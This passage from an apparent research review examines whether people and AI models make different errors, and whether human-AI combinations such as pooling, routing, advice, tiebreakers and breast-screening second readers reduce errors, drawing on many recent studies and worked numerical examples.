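Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ for nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average φ between two models was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine gave the same wrong answer on 29 items, so checking for disagreement would have missed those errors.

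Using models from different companies did little to make their errors less similar. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average φ to 0.46.

In Kohli's study, the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. However, the correlation between models' errors (φ) was 0.44 on a separate test that did not use those labels. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average φ fell to 0.06. This suggests that models share weaknesses beyond the cases that people find difficult, although Kohli grouped the items only roughly by level of disagreement.

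Numerical estimates show similar overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that call for a rough calculation, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.83. A few very large errors inflated that figure, and measures less sensitive to them gave 0.60 to 0.69. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three larger models on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Surprising events probably inflate these correlations, as in Byun and Wilder's study.

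### Comparing people with AI on the same questions

Shi and colleagues compared people and models on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. They screened more than forty existing tests and kept tasks relevant to AI safety on which a trial model scored below 70%. They recruited 416 paid online raters, some of whom answered with AI assistance. Three unaided raters formed a committee for each question, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Shi and colleagues also collected five responses to each question from both Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and used each model's most common response as its answer.

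The committees were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7%. These three figures are enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13.0% of questions (0.375 × 0.347). Both were wrong on 22.0%, which gives a φ of 0.39. The published figure of 0.41 is for the 3,163 questions that Shi and colleagues kept for testing.

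The committees were right on 62.5% of all questions but corrected only 37% of Sonnet's errors, so people do fail on many of the same questions as the AI. They were still better at correcting Sonnet than a second AI was. On the test questions, Gemini and the committees were almost equally accurate (64.9% and 64.6%), but Gemini corrected only 24% of Sonnet's errors, while the committees again corrected 37%. This is the best evidence so far that people fail differently enough from AI to be useful as a check on it.

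Some datasets were harder than others for both people and Sonnet, so pooling them could have made φ misleadingly high. To check how much this matters, we can calculate φ for each dataset from the accuracies that Shi and colleagues report for the test questions.

| Task | Questions | Committee right | Sonnet right | Committee right when Sonnet is wrong | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural facts | 1,227 | 71% | 73% | 40% | 0.42 |
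| Should a household robot do this task? | 511 | 85% | 78% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Which chatbot reply did the user prefer? | 412 | 46% | 53% | 36% | 0.18 |
| Is this AI's message deceptive? | 371 | 47% | 47% | 28% | 0.41 |
| Facts that require a web search | 240 | 80% | 81% | 53% | 0.33 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 238 | 40% | 49% | 22% | 0.37 |
| Is this AI agent behaving suspiciously? | 106 | 61% | 69% | 52% | 0.13 |
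| Bias and fairness | 58 | 38% | 84% | 44% | −0.06 |

The average φ within a dataset, weighted by the number of questions, is 0.38, so pooling the datasets explains little of the overlap. Differences in difficulty within each dataset may explain much more.

The table also shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to a backup's value. The committees did best on the robot tasks, with 85% right, but caught fewer than half of Sonnet's errors there. On suspicious AI agents they were right only 61% of the time, yet they caught about half of Sonnet's errors. (The last two rows are rough, because Sonnet made only 33 errors on one task and 9 on the other.)

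Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also found differences between subjects. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, they estimated how much of an AI's evidence people already have when answering multiple-choice questions. The estimate was about 20% for mathematics, 4% for physics and zero for moral reasoning. They suggest that people and AI rely on the same procedures in mathematics but reason more idiosyncratically about morals. The order of the subjects was the same for both models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. But two estimation methods gave different results for which model's evidence overlapped more with people's, so the study doesn't show whether more capable models become more or less like people.

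### Different abilities or different thresholds?

Two judges can disagree because they notice different things or because one is more cautious. Shi and colleagues' analysis of the disagreements suggests that caution explains part of the difference between the committees and Sonnet. On robot tasks that spelled out the objects and actions involved, the committees refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only 2 that the committees accepted. But the committees also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 1 that the committees accepted. A more cautious Sonnet might therefore have refused some of the 48 unsafe tasks without human help.

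Sonnet was more likely than the committees to call reports by an AI trading agent that had received insider tips deceptive. It wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that the committees judged correctly, while the reverse happened only twice. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that the committees missed.

This distinction matters to designers because a threshold is easy to change. If an AI misses dangers that it could have flagged, a stricter setting may let it catch some of the cases a human backup would have caught, though it will also raise more false alarms. Changing the setting won't help if the AI can't distinguish the dangerous cases at all.

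The results have other limits as a guide to using experts as a backup for AI. The raters were not specialists. A specialist might correct more of the AI's errors, or might share more of them after learning from the same sources. Committees also did better than individual raters. On cultural facts, for instance, committees were right 71% of the time and individuals 60%. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks on which AI often fails, so their results provide little evidence of how much people help when AI errors are rare.

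Wrong answer keys could also raise φ. Shi and colleagues required the answers in each dataset to be at least 90% accurate, so up to 10% could be wrong. When a person and an AI both give the right answer but the key is wrong, the question counts as a joint error. This would inflate the overlap between two AIs as well as between people and AI, so it would distort the absolute figures more than the comparison.

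### Choosing between the two answers

A perfect selector would have been right on 78.0% of the 3,957 questions, nearly 13 points above Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried many ways to get some of this gain. Most used confidence, which they measured by asking the model how sure it was or by checking how often it repeated an answer across five attempts. One rule chose the more confident side's answer. Another used the human's answer only when the AI's confidence was low, and a third used past results to predict which side would be right.

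Researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, including pairings with raters who had AI assistance. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average outcome was 0.3 points worse than using the better of the human and AI sources alone. For unaided committees paired with Sonnet, the best rule raised accuracy by 0.9 points, out of a possible 12.1. The largest gain was on facts that require a web search, where accuracy rose from 81% to 86%.

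Confidence was not informative enough. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer by Sonnet, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the three raters distinguished right from wrong committee answers only 64% of the time.

On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while the committee was right. This consistency looked like certainty, so the rule kept Sonnet's answer. With Gemini, the rule based on past results always chose the AI, so it missed all 418 questions that only the committee had answered correctly.

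Shi and colleagues also tested signals other than confidence. They had a language model read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it, using patterns from an earlier study of where people do better. This did about one point worse than the AI alone, although the difference could be due to chance. They also trained programs to predict errors from the internal activity of a smaller model, but this didn't produce a consistent gain across the datasets either.

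People and AI can thus make usefully different errors without anyone being able to exploit the difference. A good selector may still be possible, since a disagreement in a real workplace could prompt an investigation, which these rules did not allow. But these failures show that adding up the errors each side could in principle correct gives a very optimistic estimate of what a backup will achieve.

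### Do better vision models make more human mistakes?

Research on image recognition has its own measure of overlap. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency to compare image classifiers with people. As Goel and colleagues explain, it starts from $c_{\text{obs}}$, the share of images on which two judges are either both right or both wrong. It then corrects for $c_{\text{exp}}$, the share one would expect from independent judges with the same accuracies:

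$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The correction matters because accurate judges often agree even when their errors are independent. Two such judges, each with 90% accuracy, match on 82% of images (0.9² + 0.1²). If they match on 85% instead, κ is only 0.17. When two judges have the same error rate, κ equals φ. Otherwise, κ is closer to zero.

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found an early sign that models trained on more data made more human-like mistakes. *LAION-C* (2025), which tested vision models on distorted images unlike those in their training data, reports κ between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models. That is well above zero, the level expected by chance, but people and models each still made many errors that the other did not.

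Newer models are also better at describing whole scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that on one set of pictures, older models' descriptions were worse than even the lowest-ranked human ones, while recent models' were similar to people's. This doesn't show whether models and people make the same errors, because a model can come closer to human performance just by making fewer errors.

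The faked photographs test recent models more directly. Tan and colleagues found that whether a person was right about an image had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.34 with whether a model was right, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between two models. People were right on 18.8% of images where most of the models were wrong, and most of the models were right on 10.4% where most people were wrong. Both groups were wrong on 15.2%.

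Adding more models would not have replaced the people. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, about four times the share expected if their errors were independent.

Thresholds again explain some of the difference between people and models. In 800 judgements of real photographs, the models never labelled one as fake, but they missed most of the fakes from the best image generators. People made mistakes in both directions. Each image also had only two or three human judgements on average, so random mistakes by individuals probably lowered the correlation with the models.

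It is therefore unclear whether better vision models err more like people. The studies use different images, tasks and measures, so comparing their figures can't establish a trend. There is reason to expect some convergence, because once a model stops missing clear images, a larger share of its remaining errors will come from images too unclear for anyone to interpret.

### How far do experts overlap with one another?

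A low φ between people and AI could mean that they have different weaknesses, or just that people make random careless slips, which don't correlate with anyone else's errors. Comparing people with one another helps to separate these explanations. If two people share more errors than a person and an AI do, the AI probably has different weaknesses from people.

The image experiment by Steyvers and colleagues showed this pattern. The evidence is weaker for language tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, far lower than those it found between AI models, but the human figures come from earlier research on other forecasts.

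Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, which implies a φ of only 0.08 to 0.16. This estimate of φ is probably too low, because Kohli simulated the panels by drawing answers at random from the same 100 people whose majority view defined the right answer. Any mistake that most of those people shared was therefore counted as correct.

Experts may well make the same mistakes as one another more often than members of the public do, since they share training, textbooks and professional rules. Even the student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment, who worked separately, made some of the same mistakes.

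In the German breast-screening study, one radiologist found, on average, 9 of the 13 cancers the program missed (69%) and 17 of the 27 the other radiologist missed (63%). By this rough comparison, the radiologists' errors may have overlapped slightly more with each other's than with the program's, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Both percentages are also too high, because they leave out cancers that all three readers missed. In the Seoul study, which included cancers that everyone had missed on the mammogram, the radiologists found only 38 (21%) of the 183 cancers that the program missed. The two studies involved different women and programs, so the missing cancers may not explain the whole gap. But a study that finds errors only when the human or the AI catches what the other missed will make them look more complementary than they are.

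## Do human-AI combinations make fewer errors in practice?

When a person and an AI make different errors, combining them helps only if some method selects the right answer when they disagree. Researchers have tried three ways of combining the two. Pooling merges separate judgements from people and AI by a fixed rule, such as a vote or a weighted score. Routing sends each case to either the person or the AI, whichever seems more likely to be right, and uses only that answer. With advice, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides.

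To show that people are a useful backup for AI, a study has to find that the combination makes fewer errors than the AI alone. Where the law requires a human decision, it may be enough for the combination to make fewer errors than a person working alone.

### Pooling diagnoses from doctors and language models

The strongest evidence for combining human and AI judgements comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written case descriptions from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had given 40,762 answers to these cases, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same descriptions to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses.

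Software first matched different names for the same disease. A diagnosis then earned one point each time it came first on a list, half a point for second place, a third of a point for third, and so on. Suppose a physician lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while a model lists the clot and then heart failure. The clot scores 1.5, pneumonia 1 and heart failure 0.5, so the clot comes first on the pooled list.

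The actual scores also included a weight for each model and one shared weight for all physicians. The researchers set these weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. A judge gained the most weight by being right when the others were wrong.

Groups that combined physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, individual models, groups of only physicians and groups of only models. Adding one physician to any of the five models improved accuracy, even though four of the models were more accurate than the average physician. Accuracy improved most for the weakest model and least for the strongest. Replacing one physician in a group with either of the two best models also made the group more accurate.

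Physicians could help because they often identified the correct diagnosis when the models missed it. The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, usually in first place. A pooled list from five physicians included it 55% to 65% of the time.

The errors still overlapped. These figures imply that the most accurate model and an individual physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their errors (φ) was therefore about 0.3.

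The type of question probably helped too. Two judges who are both wrong on a yes-or-no question must give the same answer. Here they could choose from more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers were spread across many diagnoses instead of adding up as the right ones did. A physician and a model were also less likely than two models to make the same wrong first choice, so their agreement is more informative.

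Zöller and colleagues caution that the gains are probably an upper bound for ordinary practice, because the platform's editors may favour cases that are interesting to learn from. The models are also several generations old. The best model gained least from a physician, so a stronger one may gain even less. The bound that Steyvers and colleagues derived implies that a partner adds nothing once it is much weaker than the other.

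### Breast screening with an AI as the second reader

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram. If they disagree, further readers decide whether to call the woman back for tests, a step called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers flag a case. Replacing one of the two readers with an AI therefore tests whether the AI and the human make different errors, and whether arbitrators can pick the right answer when the two disagree.

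Humans and AI make different errors in breast cancer screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used the records of 115,973 women to simulate replacing one of two human readers with a Google program. Before arbitration, the number of cancers flagged rose by 18–20%, to 10.2 per 1,000 women. The human and the program together flagged 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had flagged.

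Most of this advantage disappeared when people had to settle the disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the same program on 45,602 women from two London centres and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs.

| Share of cancers flagged | Before arbitration | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 55.7% | 48.0% |
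| One human reader and the AI | 65.4% | 49.2% |

The percentages are low because they include cancers found only between screenings or at the next screening three years later. Adding the AI instead of a second person gave an advantage of almost 10 percentage points before arbitration and 1.2 points after it, though the smaller difference could be due to chance. The readers had overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged.

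Some of these decisions were reasonable. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those 84. Arbitration also removed about 3,900 false alarms. In about half of the 93 cases, however, the readers said the woman's earlier mammograms had changed their decision. Extra information, which is supposed to be one of people's advantages over AI, sometimes accompanied the rejection of a correct warning here.

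The main benefit was therefore less work rather than fewer errors. Warren and colleagues estimate that using the AI reduced reading time by 40% for the mammograms it could process, even though arbitrations rose by 53%. ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women in Stockholm, tested the arrangement in live screening. AuntMinnie, a medical imaging news site, reported that a radiologist plus AI performed comparably to two radiologists.

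In MASAI, a larger Swedish trial, radiologists instead had the AI's help while reading mammograms. As *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes, about 90% of mammograms went to one radiologist with AI instead of two without it. The trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the AI-assisted group had 12% fewer cancers appear between screenings, with no increase in false alarms.

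This is strong evidence that AI can improve on radiologists working without it. It doesn't show that the radiologists improved on the AI, because the trial had no group screened by AI alone. The British studies allow a rough comparison. The program alone flagged 54% of cancers across the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied, and raised false alarms for 5.7% of women without cancer. After arbitration, the human-AI combination in London flagged 49% of cancers and raised false alarms for 3.2% of women without cancer. The people seem to have helped mainly by removing false alarms, while also dismissing some cancers that the program had flagged.

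### When a person decides with AI advice

Researchers have most often studied arrangements in which a person makes the final decision after receiving the AI's input. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. More than 95% of the human-AI systems used this arrangement.

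On average, the combinations did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The pooled effect was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), measured as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The combinations did better than people alone, with an effect of 0.64, so AI advice usually helped people. Comparing the combinations with the stronger of the two is a demanding standard, since it assumes that someone knows in advance which one is stronger.

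Results varied widely between tasks. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same procedure and equally accurate AI on two tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI advice |
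|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People who judge hotel reviews little better than chance have little basis for overruling the AI. If this is right, advice becomes a less effective way of using human judgement as AI improves, because the AI will outperform people on more tasks.

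Results also varied by type of task, with a loss of 0.27 for decisions between fixed options and a gain of 0.19 for creative tasks such as writing, although the gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

These experiments may have given people too little chance to learn when the AI fails. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. A typical experiment had 30 questions and no practice. Among conditions where the AI explained its answers, the average effect was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The result is promising, but none of the studies varied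 feedback experimentally, so other differences between them might explain it.

How often the AI is wrong matters too. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o changed from a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of questions and from right to wrong on 8.6%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 25% and 12.3%. The smaller model did more harm mainly because its advice was wrong on 58% of questions, compared with 31% for GPT-4o, and not because its users were noticeably more likely to accept wrong advice. Both models produced a large net gain, but only compared with people working alone.

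### Choosing one judge for each question

Routing prevents people from misusing advice, because a rule chooses between two separate answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 online participants, using questions that covered science, fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deception.

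On the 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule used the human answer only when the model's confidence was low and, in one version, human confidence was high. It was right 69.3% of the time. The gain of 0.4 percentage points over the model alone is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

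One reason is that the AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so even always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given an accuracy of about 78%. These figures also imply that the people were right on about 29% of the questions the AI got wrong, and that the AI was right about three times as often as the people when only one of them was right.

The other reason is that the model's confidence did not help identify the 8.9%. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Low confidence was also a poor reason to ask a person, because on the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people were right only 28.4% of the time.

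The disagreements showed some patterns that a better rule might use. In one set of conversations, people were better at noticing manipulation, and the model was better at noticing technical threats. But Shi and colleagues later tried routing by such patterns and by confidence, with little success. The participants in both studies were not specialists, and experts could have changed the results considerably on the hardest science questions.

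### Why honest probabilities are not enough

Better confidence ratings would help, but they cannot guarantee that following the more confident of two judges will work well, even if both are calibrated. A judge is calibrated if their probabilities match what happens, so that 80% of the cases they rate as 80% likely to be positive turn out to be positive.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) studied fixed rules that turn several judges' probabilities into a yes or no. They proved that if a rule is guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate judge, it must in effect always follow the same judge, except when another judge is completely certain.

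An invented example shows how combining can go wrong. A doctor and an AI each estimate the probability that 100 patients have a disease.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Truth | More confident judge's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | All have it | Right |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | None has it | Wrong |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | None has it | Wrong |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | All have it | Wrong |

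The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor estimates an 80% chance of disease for 75 patients, 60 of whom have it, and a 40% chance for 25 patients, 10 of whom have it. The same counts hold for the AI. Alone, each correctly diagnoses 75 of the 100 patients. But following the more confident of the two gives the right diagnosis for only 60, and so does averaging their estimates.

An estimate of 80% is reliable on average, but not when the other judge estimates 40%. Someone with records of both judges' past estimates could discover this. If they then answered "no disease" whenever the two judges disagreed, they would be right about 90 patients instead of 60, using the same estimates.

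The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't imply that combinations usually fail. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that allow other methods to succeed: independence between the judges, and data on how their answers relate to each other and to the truth. Zöller and colleagues had some of both when they pooled diagnoses. The physicians and models answered separately, and the weights came from cases with known answers.

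The exception for certainty also suggests a limited role for a human backup. One judge could make all the decisions, and the other could step in only to correct obvious mistakes. This is safe if the second judge is always right when certain, as an automated line-calling system in tennis may be. People are sometimes wrong when they feel certain, so an organisation would have to check their record before relying on their corrections.

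### Counting the same evidence twice

Another problem for a person who receives AI advice is correlation neglect, the mistake of treating shared evidence as if it came from two separate sources.

Suppose a patient starts with a 50% chance of having a disease. A blood test multiplies the odds of disease by four, and the doctor's physical examination divides them by eight. The odds are then 4 to 8, a probability of 33%. An AI that has seen only the blood test correctly reports a probability of 80%. The doctor has already taken the blood test into account, so the report adds no new evidence. A doctor who treats it as new will multiply the odds by four again, to 16 to 8, or 67%, and wrongly conclude that the patient is more likely than not to have the disease.

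In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, weak AI advice can do harm. If the AI's information overlaps moderately with the person's, advice becomes worthwhile once the AI is strong enough. With high overlap, a person with advice is never the best choice, so as the AI improves, the best decision-maker changes directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

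Whether the overlap is low, moderate or high, the AI alone eventually does best, because the person keeps counting some evidence twice. This conclusion assumes that people don't learn to use the AI better and that the overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves. The second assumption is plausible if the AI draws on a fixed set of sources, but less so if it gains access to new ones, such as medical records.

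Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that the problem is real. In that experiment, AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse under some conditions, and the radiologists combined the predictions with their own information imperfectly. Correlation neglect is one such error, but people can also make the opposite error of giving good advice too little weight.

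### Which arrangements realise the gain?

Separate human and AI judgements are most useful when disagreements are settled by something other than the judges' own confidence, such as a record of past performance, another competent person or a further test. Most of the possible gain is lost when confidence alone determines whose judgement to use, or when people receive AI advice but never find out when it was wrong.

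*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advice with separate judgement, using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. In one arrangement, a person decided after seeing the AI's answer. In the other, a person and the AI judged separately, and if they disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. The researchers simulated the tiebreaks by pairing people who had judged the same case unaided.

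The tiebreaker arrangement was more accurate on all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points, because the arrangements handled disagreements between the person and the AI differently. The AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong in about 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in about 13%.

| How the disagreement ends | Right when AI is right | Right when AI is wrong | Right answers per 100 cases |
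|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides with AI advice | 34% | 80% | 17.5 |
| Second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% | 21.0 |
| Always follow the AI | 100% | 0% | 21 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published averages and counts only the cases of disagreement. People who had advice mostly kept their own answers. They switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they had only a weak sense of when to trust it. In these experiments they used the AI too little overall, so correlation neglect cannot fully explain poor results from advice.

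In the table, the tiebreaker arrangement was on average right about as often as the AI alone, though it did better on some datasets and worse on others. It was also worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the AI more than half the time, because people tended to find the same cases difficult. Overall accuracy improved only because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Where an uncorrected AI error would do much more harm than a human one, the more accurate arrangement could therefore be the worse choice.

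A skilled tiebreaker makes a large difference. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, Berger and colleagues divided people into three groups by unaided accuracy. With a tiebreaker from the best group, the arrangement beat AI advice by 17 points when the first person was from the weakest group, and by 5.6 points when the first person was also from the best. With a tiebreaker from the weakest group, the arrangement did slightly worse than AI advice. Tiebreaks were needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so a hospital could have junior staff give the first judgement and reserve its best diagnosticians for the disagreements.

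Records of past performance can also go out of date. Kelly and colleagues set their program's threshold for flagging a mammogram using data from about 2016, then ran the program silently at two London screening services in 2023. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers had to change the threshold after about two weeks because the program would otherwise have sent far more disagreements to arbitration than the services had planned for.

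## What happens when people see the AI's answer before judging?

In the tiebreaker arrangement, nobody saw the AI's answer before judging. In many workplaces people see it first, so the AI's errors can cause them to make the same errors, in addition to any they would have shared with it anyway.

Suppose a person copies the AI's answer on a fraction $c$ of cases, whether or not it is right, and judges the rest unaided. If $A_H$ and $A_{AI}$ are the accuracies of the person and the AI working alone, and $q$ is the person's unaided correction rate, then with advice

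$$\text{accuracy} = (1-c)\,A_H + c\,A_{AI}, \qquad \text{correction rate} = (1-c)\,q$$

If the AI is more accurate than the person, copying its answers raises the person's accuracy but lowers their correction rate. In the earlier example with independent errors, the AI was right on 95% of cases and the person on 80%. Copying half the time would raise the person's accuracy to 87.5% and cut their correction rate from 80% to 40%. Someone who copied every answer would be right 95% of the time but would correct none of the AI's errors.

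As the AI improves, average accuracy becomes a poorer measure of how much accuracy people lose on the cases it gets wrong. If the AI is right on 95% of cases, a one-point gain on those cases offsets a 19-point loss on the other 5%.

Both effects appear in *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, which tested inexperienced doctors on children's X-rays. With AI help, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandoned a correct one in 1.5%. Their accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, but the AI was wrong in every case where they abandoned a correct diagnosis.

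### Higher accuracy, fewer corrections

Some raters in the study by Shi and colleagues had one of two kinds of AI assistance. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three answers with a short reason for each, and raters saw them in random order without Sonnet's confidence in each. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

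| | Right overall | Right when the model is right | Right when the model is wrong | φ with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, unaided committees | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 0.39 |
| Sonnet, committees shown its candidate answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 0.62 |
| Gemini, unaided committees | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 0.41 |
| Gemini, committees given its subtasks | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 0.68 |

(The second and last columns are calculations from the published figures.)

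Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the correction rate fell by 14 to 16 points. The earlier argument for human raters was that their errors overlapped less with Sonnet's than Gemini's did. That advantage disappeared with assistance: the assisted committees had a φ of 0.62 with Sonnet, compared with 0.60 between Gemini and Sonnet. They also corrected a slightly smaller share of Sonnet's errors than Gemini had on the test questions.

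Committees judging detailed plans for a household robot recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans unaided, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. With assistance, they also accepted more of the safe plans. Assistance therefore seems to have made them more willing to approve plans, which is dangerous in an overseer.

Raters also made little use of the alternatives. Sometimes Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right. Among raters who picked a candidate in those cases, only 11% chose the right one on the deception questions, and 16% did on the questions about which chatbot reply a user preferred. They couldn't see which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they weren't just deferring to its ranking. They probably found the wrong answer, or the reason given for it, more convincing. Gemini's subtasks often left raters with little to do, and on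 cultural facts Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks.

Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons between conditions, which do not identify the causal effect of assistance. The table also compares people with each model's standalone answers, which could differ from what raters saw. On two sets of factual questions, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants could not. That may be why committees were 26.3 points less accurate when they saw Sonnet's candidates on facts that require a web search.

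### How advice leads people into error

*Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the phrase "automation bias" to a study of pilots in simulated flight. The pilots made errors of commission, by following wrong advice, and errors of omission, by failing to act because the computer gave no warning. In later experiments, students monitored simulated flight instruments with an imperfect automated aid. Many followed the aid even when it contradicted the other instruments, which the experimenters had told them were completely reliable.

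The 2009 review argues that advice can cause errors in several ways besides complacency, including among people who distrust the machine. On this view, blaming complacency and prescribing training, as designers often do, is too simple.

Seeing the AI's answer first can cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" on a screen may look first for signs of pneumonia and give less weight to whatever doesn't fit. People may also stop looking sooner if they think the computer has already checked everything, or if they are short of time. A program that marks many harmless features takes up the doctor's time, so it can cause the doctor to miss a problem even when one of its marks is correct.

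When an AI flags nothing, people can also take that as a sign that nothing is wrong, often with good reason. Suppose 1 in 125 women screened has cancer, and a program marks 90% of the cancers but also puts marks on 70% of healthy women's mammograms. Among women whose mammograms have no marks, only about 1 in 370 has cancer. It makes sense for a busy reader to spend less time on unmarked mammograms, but the program has missed any cancers in them, so only the reader can catch those.

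Readers may also start to dismiss moderately suspicious features that the program hasn't marked, though they would once have followed them up. A clinic can recall only so many women for tests, so readers who recall more women because of the program's marks have to recall fewer of the others.

The confidence an AI displays may also influence people, though the evidence is weak. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, a test of decision-making in organisations, people were right 45.1% of the time when wrong advice came with low confidence and 40.4% when it came with high confidence, but the study's main analysis found no statistically significant effect of confidence. If people do rely on displayed confidence, they will be most vulnerable to the errors the AI is most confident about, such as Sonnet's errors on the unsafe robot tasks where it gave the same wrong answer five times.

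### Wrong prompts on mammograms

The sequential model of a radiologist and a detection program did not show whether the program's failures mislead radiologists or just occur on cancers they would miss anyway.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 cases, half of them cancers, along with marks from a program called R2 ImageChecker. They deliberately included many cancers that the program had missed. The readers did so badly that the researchers then gave the same cases, without the marks, to 19 other readers.

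| What the program did | Number of cancers | Readers with marks: cancers recalled | Readers without marks: cancers recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
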